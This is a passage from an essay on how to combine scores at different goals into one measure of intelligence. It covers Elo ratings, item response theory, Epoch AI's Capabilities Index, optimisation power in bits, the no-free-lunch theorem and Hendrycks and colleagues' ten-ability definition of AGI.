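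This method assumes that one standard deviation is worth the same at every goal, which is doubtful if people differ a lot at some goals and very little at others. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders in the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points. The AI moved the average listener only 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, but that lead was more than six standard deviations. On this scale, the AI's score for influence would outweigh almost any difference at the other three goals.

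The 0.7 points are an estimate of true differences in skill. The debaters' measured results varied much more, but mostly because of luck. One standard deviation in those results would still count as much as one standard deviation in forecasting, which a long record can measure well.

The four scores also need to come from the same population. An average superforecaster is far above the mean for the general public but at the mean for superforecasters.

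### Ratings from head-to-head contests

Chess federations rate players by who beats whom. In the *Elo* system, the chance that player 1 beats player 2 depends only on the gap between their ratings, R₁ and R₂ (ignoring draws):

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂) / 400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time. The same system can rate persuaders if two of them argue opposite sides, or songwriters if listeners compare two songs at a time. Listeners only have to say which song is better, not how good each one is.

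The system assumes that one number per contestant is enough to predict the results. Suppose listeners usually prefer a folk singer to a rapper, the rapper to a pianist, and the pianist to the folk singer. If the preferences are equally strong, all three musicians end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

A 200-point Elo gap means a 76% chance of winning whichever of the four goals is being measured, but the size of the gap between two people depends on how long each contest lasts. Suppose one forecaster has a 55% chance of being more accurate than another on any single question. If every question is a separate contest, her rating will be about 35 points higher. If a contest consists of 101 independent questions and whoever is more accurate on most of them wins, she will win about 84% of contests and her rating will be about 290 points higher.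 To compare her lead with a songwriter's, somebody has to decide how many forecasts are equivalent to one song.

### Item response theory

Solution rates have a different problem, which is that solving half of a hard set of puzzles may take more ability than solving most of an easy set. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to design and score tests, estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function:

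Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply the question separates people whose ability is above its difficulty from those whose ability is below it. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

With a slope of 1, someone who solves 73% of puzzles with a difficulty of 0 has an ability of about 1. Someone who solves only 50% of puzzles with a difficulty of 1.5 has an ability of 1.5, so they rank higher. The two needn't have tried any of the same puzzles, as long as enough other people tried both sets to show how much harder the second set is.

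A question that nearly everybody gets right or nearly everybody gets wrong reveals little about who is better. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures precisely, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widely covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

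The standard model assumes that a single ability explains how all the answers are related, which may be reasonable for a set of similar puzzles. One model of puzzles, forecasts, songs and conversations would still produce a single θ for each person, but only by assuming that one ability explains performance on all four goals. The correlations of around 0.2 between mental tests and the other three goals suggest that this model would fit people's results badly. Fitting a separate model to each goal avoids the assumption but gives four abilities on four scales, and the models don't show how much of one is worth how much of another.

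### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index relies on a relative of item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Unlike ordinary item response theory, the method uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, which developers often don't publish.

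The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. The predictions stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different curve could fit the same scores with the top of the scale stretched out.

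One way to interpret the index's points is to relate them to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length.

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. Several Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark but lower on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

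The choice of benchmarks affects the index's weights, even though nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that if Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much, although the models would have answered the same questions. *Epoch AI's Domain-specific ECI* shows the effect of this choice by recalculating the index from only the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics.

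The index covers the four goals unevenly. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use Elo-style ratings, and a shift in opinion would need rescaling to fit. Its difficulty ratings also reflect how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. A puzzle that most people solve in half a minute can count as very difficult if models usually fail it.

### How stable combined rankings are

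Small differences in a combined score are weak evidence about which model is better. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models gives 90% intervals for each one:

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 |

Each model's interval overlaps with the next one's, but o1's is entirely below o3's. A model's value can also change without a retest, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive.

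Changing the benchmarks in an index matters less when most of them rank models similarly. Epoch AI found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so an index built from those with the lowest correlations might give quite different results.

Changing the index may affect broad conclusions less than it affects the order of two close rivals. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of the AI models that academic papers evaluate, repeated its analysis using an index from the company Artificial Analysis instead of Epoch AI's. Its first two results kept the same direction, though the Artificial Analysis index was available for only 55% of the papers.

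Averaging ranks instead of scores creates another kind of instability, because adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tests and loses to it on a third. X's ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and Y's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so X leads. Then two new models are added that rank below both X and Y on the first two tests but between them on the third. X is now fourth on the third test, so its total rises to 6, while Y's stays at 5. Y now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed and both new models have worse totals than they do.

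### Bits as a shared unit

Yudkowsky's optimisation power avoids some of these problems because it measures improbability, which has the same unit for any goal. Somebody still has to choose a baseline for what chance would do. Suppose we use a randomly chosen person as the baseline for A and B, and assume scores follow a bell curve. About 2.3% of people would then forecast at least as well as A, so A's forecasting measures log₂(1 / 0.023), or about 5.5 bits.

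| | Forecasting | Problem solving | Artefacts | Influence | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

With equal weights, B leads when scores are in standard deviations, but A leads when they are in bits, because exceptional scores count for more in bits. Going from the mean to one standard deviation above it adds about 1.7 bits, and going from one to two adds about 2.8. Exceptional scores count for less when percentiles are averaged, and B then leads by 79 to 68. Changing the unit can therefore reverse a ranking even when the stated weights stay the same.

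Adding bits across goals also assumes that success at one goal is unrelated to success at the others. If people who forecast well are somewhat more likely to solve puzzles well, A's combination of the two is less rare than the sum implies.

Optimisation power also uses only the order of an agent's preferences, not their strength. Suppose chance is equally likely to produce a worthless song, a good one or an excellent one, which a songwriter values at 0, 3 and 4. A method that always produces the good song scores about 0.58 bits. A method that produces the excellent song half the time and the worthless one otherwise scores about 0.79 bits on average, even though its songs have an average value of 2, compared with 3 for the first method.

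We could try to design a better measure by listing what it should do:

- It changes gradually when the probabilities or values change gradually.
- It stays the same if we express value in a different unit or count it from a different zero.
- It equals zero if the agent leaves the expected value unchanged.
- It is higher whenever the expected value is higher.
- A random choice between two plans scores the average of the two plans' scores.

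Each condition seems reasonable, but any measure that meets them all is just the agent's expected gain in value divided by some unit, so it adds hardly any information beyond expected value. Yudkowsky's bits meet only the second and fifth conditions. Dropping the fifth condition permits a more distinctive measure, the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have been enough to do as well as the agent did.

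If we keep all five conditions, somebody still has to choose a unit for each measure. The unit for songs could be the difference in value between silence and a hit, and the unit for forecasts could be the difference between a useless forecast and a perfect one. But choosing these units also decides how many songs are worth a good forecast, which is what we wanted to find out by using a shared unit.

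### Achievement relative to difficulty

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, proposes comparing an agent's achievement with the difficulty of its goal. He defines difficulty as the goal's complexity, C, divided by the agent's expected ability at goals of that kind, Q. Complexity is the least information that an agent would need to achieve the goal completely. If I is what the agent actually achieves, its score is:

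Score = (C / Q) × (I / Q) = C × I / Q²

Suppose all three quantities are in the same units of information. If C is 40 and Q is 20, the goal has a difficulty of 2, and an agent that achieves 20 scores 2. On an easy goal with a complexity of 10, the same agent would score only 0.25 for achieving 10. In principle, the score can compare any two goals because it contains no task-specific measures, such as probabilities of rain or ratings of songs.

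The formula is very sensitive to expected ability, because Q appears twice. A beginner with an expected ability of 10 who also achieved 20 on the harder goal would score 8, four times the first agent's score for the same result. Beginners therefore score higher for surprising success, but so does anyone whom the tester has underestimated. Hochberg accepts that an individual agent's expected ability may be impossible to estimate, since practice on one goal changes what to expect on the next, so he suggests using a population's ability instead.

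That makes it fairer to compare agents pursuing the same goal. Comparisons between goals still depend on how accurately testers estimate the population's ability. If they underestimate people's ability at songwriting by 10%, every songwriter's score will be about 23% too high compared with the forecasters' scores. Testers would also need to know how much information it takes to write a good wedding song, which nobody knows.

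Hochberg also points out that any definition of intelligence with several parts has arbitrary weights. For example, one student might use a clever method but get the wrong answer, while another guesses correctly. The guesser would get full marks on a multiple-choice test, but an examiner who cares about the method would prefer the first student.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If we weight every possible problem equally to try to avoid arbitrary choices, any two search methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average, according to the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

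Something similar happens with forecasts. Three days that can each be wet or dry have eight possible patterns. One forecaster predicts that each day will be like the day before, and another predicts the opposite. Each makes two forecasts per pattern, or 16 in total, and gets exactly eight right. If all patterns are equally likely, yesterday's weather is useless for predicting today's. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that such theorems make cognition impossible in a universe with maximum disorder.

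The usual reply is that real problems aren't an even sample of all possible problems. Wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first forecaster will do better in most places. Legg and Hutter's formula includes a similar assumption by giving simple environments more weight, although which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine.

This reply explains how one agent can be more intelligent than another in the world as it is. But it also means that a total can distinguish A from B only if somebody assumes which problems matter. Weighting four goals equally is one such assumption, and it is no more neutral than weighting them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

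### Weights set by importance

One way to base the weights on evidence is to set them by how often each capability appears in real tasks. *Artificial Analysis' Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes that do this for individual professions or fields. In *Artificial Analysis' Engineering Index*, knowledge of engineering counts for 30%, and science and reasoning for 20% each. The other 30% is split equally between "agentic" coding, in which the AI works through a programming task by itself, and other agentic knowledge work.

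These weights are useful to someone choosing a model for an engineering firm. A campaign organisation would need different weights and might rank the same models in a different order.

A rare task can also be more important than a common one. A flood forecaster may issue routine forecasts on 364 days of the year and a warning that saves lives on the other. Weighting by frequency would make the warning count for less than 0.3% of the score. Weighting by the harm that mistakes cause would reflect importance better, but somebody would have to estimate that harm.

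Any weighted average also assumes that success at one goal can make up for failure at another. That is reasonable if A can earn enough from forecasting to pay someone else to write the songs. It is less reasonable if the same person has to forecast a flood and persuade people to leave their homes, because an accurate forecast is of little use if nobody acts on it.

### Ten equally weighted abilities

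Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, combine ten abilities into one score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and an AI that does so at everything on their list scores 100%. The abilities come from *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, which psychologists developed by analysing the correlations among many mental tests. Each counts for 10%:

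| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

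GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect the size of the gap. If general knowledge counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score about 51% and GPT-5 about 72%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 21.

The ten abilities only partly match the four goals. On-the-spot reasoning is close to solving new problems, and the tests of memory retrieval include coming up with many ideas quickly. Forecasting accuracy and success at changing people's minds are not among the ten abilities, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that several of the ten include social skills.

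The psychological theory doesn't determine how much weight each ability should get. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which originated independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities that one version of the theory includes. This in effect gives those abilities a weight of zero. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total, so an AI with full marks for every kind of reasoning and none for sensing and moving would score 50%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same weights and justifies them with research on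 how much human thinking depends on the body.

The averaging is as debatable as the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an ordinary average lets great strength in one ability hide the absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines an AI that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing long-term memories. Its speed earns it 9 points, the same as it would get for scoring 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed, although being unable to remember anything new seems a much more serious failure than being slow.

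A geometric mean, like the one Kim and Runco use for creativity, would prevent this by giving an overall score of zero to any AI that scores zero on one ability. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so both would score zero overall, and the result would not show any of GPT-5's improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that their total could mislead. They give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but can't store memories, and recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the total.

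### When a profile is better than one number

A profile reports the score for each goal separately. It adds little to a single number when one agent is at least as good as another at everything, as GPT-5 was relative to GPT-4, or when the scores nearly always rise and fall together. A single number is also convenient for tracking average progress over several years, as long as the tests and weights stay the same.

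The argument for a profile is stronger when reasonable people could choose weights that put different agents first, as with A and B. An employer who needs only one agent still has to choose, but can use weights that suit the job instead of somebody else's. The employer can also set a minimum for one goal. For example, rejecting any agent whose influence score is below the human mean would rule out A, whatever its average.

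Even the score for a single goal may need to be split into separate parts. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, observes that a baker can improve by making cakes faster, making more of them, or making better ones. Ten times as fast has a clear meaning, but nobody knows what it would mean for a song to be ten times as good. If an AI writes songs of similar quality to a songwriter's a thousand times faster, reporting speed and quality separately is more informative than multiplying them.

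Learning may also deserve its own entry. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, distinguishes the ability to choose the best actions now from the ability to improve over a lifetime. An employer hiring for a month should care mostly about A's and B's present scores, but one hiring for ten years should also consider how quickly each improves.

A profile is most useful to someone choosing a team. Suppose a third candidate, C, scores 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 on the four goals, an average of 0.925. C and B have the highest averages, but if each task goes to whichever of them does it better, the pair's scores are the same as C's alone. Hiring A and B instead would give the firm 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5, an average of 1.5, although A has the lowest average of the three.
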